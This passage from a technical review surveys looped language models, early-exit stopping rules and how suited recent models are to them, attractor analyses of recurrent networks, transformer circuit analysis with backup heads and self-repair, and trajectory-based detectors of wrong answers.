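Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, tested the larger Ouro model on evaluating logical circuits, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 53.0% after one loop to 64.2% after four, the number used in training, and fell to 58.3% after 32.

Ouro normalises its state between loops. To test whether this keeps extra loops usable, Viakhirev and colleagues trained 19-million-parameter models for four loops, with and without normalisation, in 16 runs each. On the circuits, the models with normalisation scored 96.3% after four loops and 58.4% after 32. The models without it scored 99.9% after four loops and 93.2% after 32. Labovich had found that normalising the state helped on other puzzles, so its effect may depend on the task and the rest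 of the design.

Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the longer state explains the difference. Without normalisation between loops, the state's length grew almost fivefold, so later updates should have changed its direction less, but they didn't measure this.

Another of their experiments shows how a comparison can exaggerate the benefit of loops. They trained models with six layers looped four times, 12 layers looped twice and 24 layers applied once, so each made 24 layer passes in training. When every model ran 32 loops, accuracy on the circuits was 90.7%, 83.8% and 49.0%. But 32 loops is eight times the number used in training for the first model and 32 times for the last, which also did four times as much computation as the first. When each model ran eight times as many loops as in training, accuracy was 90.7%, 91.8% and 82.8%, too close to distinguish with six runs each. On a pointer-following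 task, the four-loop model still scored higher, with 95.7% against about 73% for each of the others.

### Settled is not the same as solved

A rule can settle on a wrong answer even when each step looks sensible. Suppose seven people in a circle hold the votes 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and want everyone to end up with the majority vote. At each step, each person adopts the majority among themselves and their two neighbours. Nobody's vote ever changes, so the system starts at a fixed point where three people hold the wrong answer.

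Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that trained models can do something similar. In the runs that failed on the group of 60 permutations, the models never got past the second position. Across 16 runs on this task, the more alike a model's successive states were, the worse it did on longer lists, with a rank correlation of −0.77. A score for whether a model reaches the same final state from different starting states also failed to identify the models that generalised, with correlations with accuracy on longer lists of −0.66 here and 0.31 and 0.21 on two other tasks. Whether the model had completed the lists of 32 used in training was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.90, 0.83 and 0.58.

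Comparisons between loops call for similar caution, because once a state has settled, skipping a loop has no effect and successive loops look alike, whatever the model did before. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can learn little about the computation from skipping or comparing loops unless they do so before the state settles.

An altered version of Ouro settles on wrong answers. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the normalisation between its loops and left the final output step unchanged, accuracy on the circuits fell to zero within four loops. The larger model at first spread its probability over almost the whole vocabulary, but by 32 loops it had become more confident in a token that was not a possible answer. On the pointer task, the smaller model gave the same token for every question. The state's length stayed within about twice its initial value, so a check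 for runaway growth would have missed the failure.

A model can also produce the right answer before its state settles. In the small models without normalisation between loops, the state kept growing while accuracy on the circuits stayed above 93%.

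## Can a model stop early once its state or prediction settles?

An ordinary transformer runs every layer for every token, even when the next token is obvious. Early exit stops at an intermediate layer or loop and uses the prediction from the state at that point. It can save a lot of computation in models trained for it. The savings are much smaller in ordinary models, and many recent ones seem to allow less saving than the models researchers first tested.

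### Three signals for stopping

A stopping rule needs a number that it can compute before the remaining layers run. Researchers use three kinds:

- confidence in the prediction, such as the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- change in the state or output, such as the cosine between successive states or the KL divergence between successive predictions
- a learned halting signal, which a small added network computes from the state

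The model stops when the number passes a threshold, but even a confident exit is wrong if later layers would reverse the prediction. In the earlier five-layer example, token A led token B by 88% to 12% after layer 3. A rule that stops at a gap of 75 points would output A there, although the full model outputs B.

### Learning when to halt

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to choose how many steps to spend on each input. The network repeats the same update, and after each step n a halting unit turns the state into a number h(n) between 0 and 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

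1. Add up h(1), h(2) and so on, and stop at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99.
2. Give each earlier step the weight h(n), and give the last step the remainder R that brings the weights to 1.
3. Pass on the weighted average of the states and outputs from all N steps.
4. During training, add τ(N + R) to the loss, where τ sets the price of computation.

If the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops at step 3 with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The step count N is 3 and the remainder R is 0.3, so the penalty τ(N + R) adds 3.3τ to the training loss. N changes only in jumps, so it gives training no useful gradient, but R does. Training lowers R by raising the earlier halting values, and once those add up to 0.99, the network stops a step sooner. Researchers must choose τ by hand, and Graves found that results depended heavily on it. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time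 for Residual Networks* (2016) applied the method to the layers of residual image networks.

Averaging states makes sense only if a mixture of two states represents a mixture of what they mean. *PonderNet* (2021) averages the losses instead. Its halting value λ(n) is the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped already, so the overall probability of stopping there is

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n−1))

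With the same three values, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.24, which leaves 0.16 for later steps. Training multiplies the loss at each step by that step's probability, so each step has to produce a usable prediction by itself.

### Confident adaptive language modelling

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compared all three signals in T5, a Google model with separate stacks of layers for reading the input and generating the output. The generating stack had eight layers, each trained to predict the next token. After each layer, the model computes a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the model outputs its current top token. Otherwise, it runs the next layer.

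The score is the gap between the top two probabilities, the cosine similarity between the two most recent states, or the output of a linear classifier trained to predict whether the current top token matches the final one.

To choose λ, the user first sets a tolerance δ for how far the outputs may differ from those of the full model, or how much worse they may be. The algorithm starts with a high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, a statistical test on sample prompts checks whether the average difference stays within δ. The algorithm stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 95% probability, this threshold keeps the average difference within δ on new prompts of the same kind, but individual outputs can still be much worse.

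On news summaries, with a tolerance of 0.02 for quality loss, the probability gap used an average of 3.75 of the eight layers and made the model 1.96 times as fast. The classifier used 6.49 layers. The cosine between states used 7.97, so it saved almost nothing. Even a small change in the state can change the top token. The probability gap requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at each layer. Computing these scores sometimes took more arithmetic than the skipped layers saved, although the model can do it in parallel with the next layer.

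Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, a rule that is given the full model's answer and stops at the first layer whose top token matches it. The oracle used only 1.53 layers per token, with almost no loss of quality. No practical rule can do this, but the result shows how much computation a better stopping signal could save in a model trained to predict from every layer.

### The missing keys and values

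Stopping a token early creates a problem for the tokens that follow. At each layer, attention uses a key and a value from every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information it passes on. If one token stops after layer 20 of 32 and a later token continues through layer 25, the stopped token has no key or value at layer 25 for the later token to use.

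Schuster and colleagues copied the stopped token's state to all the skipped layers and let each layer apply its own key and value matrices. With the oracle, the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, versus 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the finished keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. A state from a lower layer can evidently replace the missing ones, but each layer needs keys and values in its own format. Producing these is much faster than running the skipped layers because the model can compute them all at once.

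Another remedy is to let the exit layer depend only on a token's position. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, points out that this keeps the keys and values correct, but the exit layer can no longer adapt to the input. *LayerSkip* (2024) uses the early layers to draft tokens and the remaining layers to check and correct them. Every layer eventually runs, but checking several drafted tokens together is faster than generating them one at a time. The method made news summarisation up to 2.16 times as fast. It requires training that randomly drops layers, especially later ones, and teaches all layers to use the same output step.

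Looped models have an advantage here because every loop uses the same key and value matrices. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) describes two options. The model can copy a token's last keys and values into the places reserved for the skipped loops, or keep only the latest ones and overwrite them at every loop. The second option saves memory but may require special training.

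Huang and colleagues tested a similar scheme in models with 1.6 billion parameters, where later tokens could read only the final keys and values of the prompt and earlier tokens. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 50.6% to 21.2% in a model trained with exactly five loops, but only from 50.3% to 47.9% in one trained with a varying number of loops. Once a state has settled, its keys and values hardly change between loops, so it matters little which loop they come from.

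### From skipped layers to saved time

Suppose 60% of tokens stop after layer 20 of 32 and the rest use every layer. The average depth is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 32 = 24.8 layers, which saves at most 22.5% of the layer computation. Generation would be at most 32/24.8 ≈ 1.29 times as fast. Computing the stopping signal and the missing keys and values reduces this gain. Reading the prompt takes as long as before, so if it accounts for 20% of the original time, the whole run would be at most 1.22 times as fast.

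Generating many texts at once reduces the gain further. Providers do this because loading a layer's weights from memory often takes longer than using them, and one load can serve every text in the batch. If half the tokens in a batch stop at layer 20, the hardware must still load layer 21 for the other half. New tokens can't take the places of those that stopped because they need the weights of layer 1. Logan cites a system in which 98% to 99% of tokens stopped early but speed improved by less than 10%.

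In a looped model, tokens at different loops can share a batch because they need the same weights. Schwethelm and colleagues built a scheduler that regroups tokens between loops. It achieved up to 99% of the estimated maximum speedup in Ouro and 83% to 96% in Huginn, where the separate opening and closing layers add overhead to regrouping. The maximum depends on how early the tokens stop.

### Do newer models leave less to skip?

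Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how well existing models suit early exit without further training. They used the logit lens to read token scores at each layer l, then computed the cosine between these and the final scores. After rescaling the cosine to a value S(l) between 0 and 1, they combined it with the share of layers that an exit would skip, w(l) = (L − l)/L:

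A(l) = S(l)^α · w(l)^(1−α)

The exponent α sets the balance between similarity and savings. A model's early-exit score is the average of A(l) over all layers except the last.

These scores fall in a narrow range. If α is 0.5 and the rescaling is (1 + cosine)/2, a 32-layer model would score about 0.67 when every layer's reading matched the final output and about 0.47 when all the earlier readings were at right angles to it.

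| Model | Year | Early-exit score | Layers skipped, knowledge questions | Layers skipped, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The last two columns come from an oracle that stops at the first layer whose scores are similar enough to the final layer's. Wei and colleagues chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

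They conclude that newer generations are less suited to early exit, but the decline is uneven. Llama's score fell after Llama 2, and other recent models such as Gemma 3 (0.42) and Ministral 3 8B (0.44) also scored low. But Qwen's score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations, and GPT-OSS-20B had the highest score. They also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token, are less suited to early exit than dense models, but GPT-OSS-20B is an exception.

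Comparisons within a single model are more convincing because they don't mix different architectures. As Pythia-12B trained, its middle layers became less similar to its final output. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also approached its final output at a later layer than the base version did.

Wei and colleagues treat the oracle's savings as an upper bound, but a different oracle might save more. Theirs stops only when the whole list of token scores is similar to the final one, whereas the oracle that Schuster and colleagues used needs only the top token to match. A model can also score low because the output step cannot read an intermediate state, even if the state contains the answer. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with the *LayerSkip* method scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original.

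### What this means for "redundant" layers

Claims that late layers are redundant often rest on experiments in which deleting one or a few layers does little harm. Early exit is a harsher test because it removes all the remaining layers at once. Suppose token A trails token B by 1.2 points after layer 20, and each of the last 12 layers adds 0.2 points to A's score. A finishes 1.2 points ahead, and would still lead if any one of those layers were removed. But if the model exits after layer 20, it predicts B.

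The low scores are therefore compatible with the deletion experiments, but they count against the stronger claim that an intermediate state already holds the finished prediction in a form the output step can read. They are also a reason not to assume that savings measured in Llama 2 or a small T5 model will hold for newer models.

Wei and colleagues also found that the similarity between intermediate and final states followed much the same curve for different inputs in almost every model. If most tokens approach their final state at a similar rate, choosing a separate exit for each token has little advantage over removing the same layers for all of them.

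### Tokens in a loop settle at different times

In looped models, researchers can observe when each token settles. Huang and colleagues did this in a Huginn-style model with 100 million parameters, trained with an average of five loops. They counted a token as settled once every later loop, up to the 32nd, changed its state by less than 2% of the state's length.

Some tokens settled at an earlier loop than tokens that came before them in the text. Across about 13,700 tokens from eight samples, the rank correlation between position and settling loop was only 0.14, and it ranged from −0.10 to 0.47 in individual samples. Settling therefore doesn't move steadily along the text, unlike the boundary of solved positions in Zhang and colleagues' permutation models.

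A token can also meet the 2% limit before it has settled. If each step is 0.9 times as long as the one before and points the same way, the steps after a 2% step add up to another 18%.

Logan measured changes in the prediction instead, in a 57-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops. A token counted as still moving if the KL divergence between successive predictions was above 0.001. The share of moving tokens was 73% at loop 6, 33% at loop 7 and 10% at loop 8. By these figures, the median token settled at loop 7, although the paper's text puts it at about loop 6.

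Stopping each token once its prediction settled gave a loss of 3.192 with an average of five loops, compared with 3.189 when every token received eight. Logan describes the saving as a 38% reduction in average depth. But giving every token five loops gave a loss of 3.199, so most of the saving comes from later loops adding little on average. Choosing which tokens to stop helped more at an average of three loops, where the loss was 3.231 instead of 3.272. The experiment saved no time because it ran all the loops and then ignored the unneeded ones.

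### Why learned halting can fail

Logan also trained a linear classifier to predict from a token's state whether its top prediction would still change. When stopping was based on this classifier, the model needed an average of 7.99 loops to match the quality of eight loops, so it saved almost no computation.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, traced a different failure to the way models learn to halt. In *PonderNet*-style training, the model's probability of stopping at a loop also sets the weight of that loop's loss. Loops where the model often stops therefore get more training than others, which makes them better places to stop. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), models trained this way on binary addition often learned to stop after a nearly fixed number of loops.

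Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some models learned a halting signal during training. Others used fixed weights for the loss at each loop and stopped when the gap between the top two token scores was large enough. Those whose weights favoured early loops reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.4 loops and 99% after about 1.55. Models with a learned linear halting signal needed 2.8 loops for 95% and never reached 98%.

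To find the cause, they froze the trained models and fitted new halting signals to their states. The new signals worked well on models trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the old ones on models that had learned to halt during training. The problem was therefore mainly in the states that joint training had produced, not in the halting network.

The results were closer for Ouro, which has its own learned halting signal. Popescu and colleagues compared this signal with the best simple rule on six benchmarks, for two sizes of the model. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. Many of the differences were small. Early stopping can therefore work in Ouro even though its state doesn't reach a fixed point.

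### Does settling time track difficulty?

Settling time tracks difficulty best when harder problems require more steps. The most efficient addition networks that Graves trained used about one extra step per digit. In the arithmetic models of Popescu and colleagues, predictions stayed uncertain for more loops when expressions had more operations. Even on such tasks, settling time does not always track difficulty. Some of the networks Graves trained on logic problems took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logical operation, the easiest case.

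In ordinary text, settling time depends more on whether further computation changes the prediction than on how hard the text is to predict. When Graves trained a network to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, it used extra steps at the spaces between words but not on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict however long the network runs.

Similarly, tokens in Logan's main model stopped after an average of 3.6 loops for spaces, 3.8 for numerals, 4.2 for punctuation and 4.3 for words. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, numerals took the most loops. Logan suggests that the stories contain simple arithmetic, which extra loops help with, while numbers on web pages are often isolated and unpredictable.

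A token can therefore settle early because it is easy, or because it is unpredictable and more loops wouldn't help. A stopping rule based on how much the state or prediction changes would stop early in both cases, whereas one based on confidence would stop early on the easy token but use every loop on the unpredictable one.

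## What do attractors and flows explain that circuits do not?

Researchers have used fixed points to explain how small trained recurrent networks do their tasks, and have confirmed these explanations by intervening on the mechanisms. They have no equally complete dynamical explanation for ordinary transformers. Circuit analysis has shown more about which parts of a transformer do what, although the circuits it identifies often leave parts out.

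### Memories stored as attractors

Between inputs, a recurrent network is an autonomous system, so its fixed points have a plain meaning. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a way to find them. If F(x) is the rate at which the state x changes, they minimise

q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖²

starting from many states that the network visits during its task. The minimum is zero only at a fixed point. Simply running the network would lead only to attractors, but this search also finds saddles, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others.

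Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse. They then searched for the trained network's fixed points and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function, and the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction.

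The saddles suggested that a pulse flips a bit in the network's memory by pushing the state past a saddle, after which the state moves to a different attractor. To test this, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of one pulse between 0 and 1. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, and when the pulse was strong enough, the state crossed the saddle and settled at the new memory.

### Counting good and bad words

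*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In these networks, each step reads one word of the text. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a nearly one-dimensional curve called a line attractor. The state's position along this curve records how positive or negative the review has been so far. Words like "great" and "horrible" move the state in opposite directions, while neutral words barely move it.

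How long the network remembers a word depends on the eigenvalues λ of its Jacobian. A disturbance along an eigenvector shrinks to about 37% of its size after

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

words. In the main example, τ was about 1,000 for the slowest direction, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999. Since the average review had about 175 words, the first words still counted at the end.

The line attractor explanation can be tested. Without input, the state should quickly reach a nearby fixed point and stay there. Positive and negative words should push the state in separable directions, and those pushes should add up along the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues confirmed these predictions in several kinds of recurrent network. They also found that the best networks were a few percentage points more accurate than models that only count words. Counting words ignores their order, so some other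 mechanism had to handle phrases such as "not bad".

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found how a recurrent network handles negation. The word "not" pushes the network's state off the line attractor, to a region where the network responds differently to the words that follow. The state then returns to the line over five to ten words. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variance in these deflections. When they removed those directions from the state at every step, the network stopped handling negation and emphasis but still added up positive and negative words.

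Adding fading modifier effects to a simple word-counting model raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.57% to 95.63%. The recurrent network reached 95.84%, so the proposed mechanism recovered about 90% of its advantage over the original model.

The explanation is convincing because it predicted the effects of interventions and was specific enough to rebuild most of the performance, without referring to any individual neuron. A plot of the trajectories could have suggested a line, but not shown that the network uses it. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the same approach extends to tasks with N categories, where the attractors form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories.

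A linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the network's next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated, and the linearised network judged reviews much less accurately than the original. The method also needs the same update rule at every step and a self-contained state, and one token's path through an ordinary transformer has neither.

### A circuit that picks the right name

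GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, the circuit works as follows:

1. Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the last token.
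3. "Name mover" heads at the last token would normally attend to any earlier name. The information from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these connections with path patching. This method replaces what one head sends to another with what it would have sent for a different sentence, and leaves the other routes between heads unchanged.

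As with the induction head, a plot of the last token's trajectory would show its vector turning towards the answer, but not that the deciding information came from the second "John", or that this information is mostly a position rather than a name. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal from the heads in step 1, performance fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The plot also wouldn't show that two heads lower the score of "Mary".

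The circuit also predicts that repeating "Mary" will cause errors, because it relies on detecting repeated names. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

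### What happens when a component is removed?

Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads and expected the model to fail. The gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers" and suspected that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had produced them.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 with its output for other prompts made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. The other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less after the replacement.

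A dynamical account might describe this compensation as a state returning to its usual path after a push, while a circuit account would attribute it to particular backup components. *Momentum Attention* (2026) offers a third interpretation, in which a conservation law makes the remaining heads in a layer share the lost function, much as current redistributes in an electrical circuit. The paper makes this suggestion in a remark and doesn't test it. The suggestion also doesn't fit compensation within a single run, because the heads in a layer work in parallel on the same input and so can't respond to one another's removal.

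*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that the final normalisation can compensate for some of the effect of removing a head, without any backup component. Suppose the final state is (6, 8), where the first number favours the correct answer. Normalisation scales the state to length 1, so the first number becomes 0.6. If we remove a head that supplied 3 of the 6, the state becomes (3, 8). Dividing by the original length would give 0.3, but the vector is now shorter, so normalisation gives 0.35 and makes up about a sixth of the loss.

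Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, came closest to comparing the circuit and dynamical accounts, although that was not their aim. They ranked heads by how much more removing each one mattered after the name movers had been removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, changed the output by a similar amount and lay at similar depths, the figure fell to 40%.

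Part of this contrast arises because Wang and colleagues chose as backups the heads with the largest direct effect once the name movers were gone. A more independent test removed the name movers and then held the heads identified by Gong and colleagues at their normal outputs. Performance fell sharply, so these heads are responsible for the compensation.

The experiment rules out a simple dynamical account in which only the size of a disturbance matters. It doesn't rule out a more detailed one, because later layers respond only to the vectors they receive. Removing three heads affects those layers just as subtracting the same vectors directly from the residual stream would. Which heads are removed therefore matters through the direction of the disturbance and the tokens it affects, and a sufficiently detailed flow would include both. That flow would still have to predict which heads respond.

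### A response that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components don't switch on when another part fails. They studied how four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons gradually. At λ = 1 it was normal, at λ = 0 it was halfway between its values for a true statement and a matching false one, and at λ = −1 it was fully swapped. For each later component r, they measured its contribution to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

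E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r means that the component contributes more as the core signal weakens. For example, if own_r is 2 and γ_r is −2, the component contributes 0 in the normal model, 2 when the core signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. Comparing only the normal model with the damaged one would make the component look like a backup that switches on when the core signal is lost.

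Sixty-eight of 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, although another smooth curve might also fit. The response levelled off when the researchers pushed the signal beyond a full swap. In the name-choosing circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

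This explanation uses both approaches. Much like an entry in a Jacobian, the slope describes how one component's effect changes with another's output, but it is defined between named components. Methods that examine only the intact model struggle to find backups, possibly because a component can have a steep slope and still contribute nothing at λ = 1.

### Disturbances and extra loops

Circuit analysis and dynamical analysis have mostly been used to study different questions about robustness. The name-choosing circuit made it possible to predict which change to a sentence would cause an error. Work on activation plateaus measured how far a state can move before the output changes, but did not identify the components responsible for this stability.

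*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a fixed vector to the residual stream and tracks the difference from the undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the part of the disturbance along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens disturbances. But growth in the stream could explain the rising cosine similarity, as with DINOv2, and the part along the added vector would also shrink if the disturbance turned in a new direction. To show that the network corrects the disturbance, researchers would need to measure all of it and find the components that cancel it. No study seems to have compared the predictions of a fitted flow and a known circuit for the same disturbances.

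To predict what extra loops will do in a looped model, we need to know both how stable its dynamics are and what procedure it follows. A dynamical quantity such as the spectral radius can indicate when extra loops are risky, but not whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of a model's procedure to predict its accuracy on lists of the trained length, but they could not use it to predict where the model would break down on longer lists.

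### Can motion reveal a wrong answer?

A trajectory could also be useful as a warning sign, even if it doesn't explain the computation. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a question with each possible answer in turn and recorded the update at every token and layer. They first tried simple measures such as step length, acceleration and curvature, but none predicted correct answers consistently across tasks. They then used a small recurrent network, an LSTM, to score each answer from the updates.

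After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets. A linear probe on the model's middle layer averaged 70.5%. Much of this gap comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which the LSTM scored 96.9%, higher than the 85.1% it reached when trained on BoolQ itself. Without BoolQ, the LSTM averaged 76.8% and the probe 72.6%.

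The LSTM also received every layer and token, so its advantage over a probe on one layer doesn't show that motion is responsible. A fairer comparison gives the same LSTM the states themselves instead of the updates. After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM did better on other datasets with states (83.6%) than with updates. The two were about equal after training on the easier ARC questions, and updates were better after training on OpenBookQA, another science dataset (76.8% against 69.9%).

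*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) tested the updates-only LSTM again, this time against a probe on the layer that worked best on validation questions. It also introduced a detector that combines the updates with two limited descriptions of the states. The first is which of 128 regions an answer's final state falls in, and the second is the direction of the states at six middle layers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method chose the correct answer.

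| Training set | Probe, same set | Updates, same set | Combined, same set | Probe, other sets | Updates, other sets | Combined, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 69.0 | 62.2 | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 79.8 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.5 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
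| Social IQa | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 86.4 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

A simple probe did as well as the updates-only method on both ARC sets when tested on the kind of question it was trained on. It usually did worse on unfamiliar datasets, except after training on ARC-Challenge. The updates-only method also scored 20 points lower on ARC-Challenge than in the original paper, possibly because of differences in training or scoring.

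The combined detector beat both in every row, which supports the paper's claim that the same motion can mean different things in different places. The full sequence of updates loses very little information, because adding them up gives every state except the starting embedding. Part of the difficulty may be getting a small classifier to reconstruct the states. The ablations by training set always keep the updates, so they don't show how well the two descriptions of the states would do alone. However, each of the three signals identified some correct answers that the others missed.

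For factual errors, an even simpler method was often more accurate than the combined detector: choosing the answer to which Llama itself gave the highest likelihood. On three tests in which the wrong answers changed one fact in a correct passage, this method was 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6% accurate, against 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5% for the combined detector. The detector did slightly better on a fourth test, which checks claims against evidence (67.1% against 65.1%).

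### One linear map for every layer

Koopman analysis looks for quantities that change linearly even when the state doesn't. Suppose a rule turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 0.8y + x²). If we also track z = x², then x becomes 0.5x, y becomes 0.8y + z and z becomes 0.25z, so the larger system is linear. Most systems need infinitely many extra quantities, so researchers approximate the larger system with a finite matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix, called modes, are patterns that grow, shrink or rotate at a fixed rate.

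Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, used the simplest version, which adds no extra quantities. For each of 57 school and university subjects, they took 100 questions and fitted one matrix to every step between layers of Qwen2.5-3B. On five subjects, the matrix predicted the next state with an average relative error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting no change. Squaring these errors suggests that the matrix explained about 40% of the typical squared update. The paper reports that the matrix explained 99% of the variance in the interior layers, but that figure includes what the residual connection copies forward.

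The 50 strongest modes served as a fingerprint of each subject. For 72% of subjects, the closest fingerprint belonged to a subject in the same broad category, such as science or the humanities, compared with about 24% expected by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched 97% of the time. Results were similar in six other models.

These fingerprints may reflect where the states lie more than how they move. Keeping all 100 modes also gave 72%. With every mode included, the fingerprint is just the space spanned by the leading directions of the states after one step, and it no longer depends on which modes grow or shrink. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare the fingerprints with a static description, such as a subject's average state, or intervene on the modes.

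### Combining the two approaches

The name-choosing circuit, which covers one type of sentence in a small model, shows how a detailed account can still be incomplete. Running only its 26 heads, with the other heads replaced by their average outputs, preserved 87% of the model's performance. But when some combinations of heads were removed from both the circuit and the full model, the two differed by up to 3.09 points, compared with a normal gap of 3.56 between the two names. The 26 heads have about 67 million combinations, too many to check. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

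The case for dynamics is strongest when many units jointly carry out a simple, repeated operation, as in the sentiment networks. Listing every neuron's contribution could easily hide that these networks are adding up evidence. But an accurate flow doesn't necessarily explain the mechanism. A few shared blocks can approximate the states of a vision transformer without showing how its own layers work, and Damirchi and colleagues note that the features their LSTM uses remain implicit.

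They suggest connecting the two by replacing the outputs of individual heads and MLPs and measuring how the LSTM's score changes. Blayney and colleagues did something similar in looped models, linking a model's attention profile to a single MLP. Because attention patterns stop changing once a loop settles, a circuit traced in one late loop should also describe the later ones.

The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured also tended to be steeper for components whose input weights lined up with the direction in which the core neurons write, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Before anyone removes anything, the weights therefore give some indication of which components will respond most strongly, but not whether a component will compensate for the loss or add to it.
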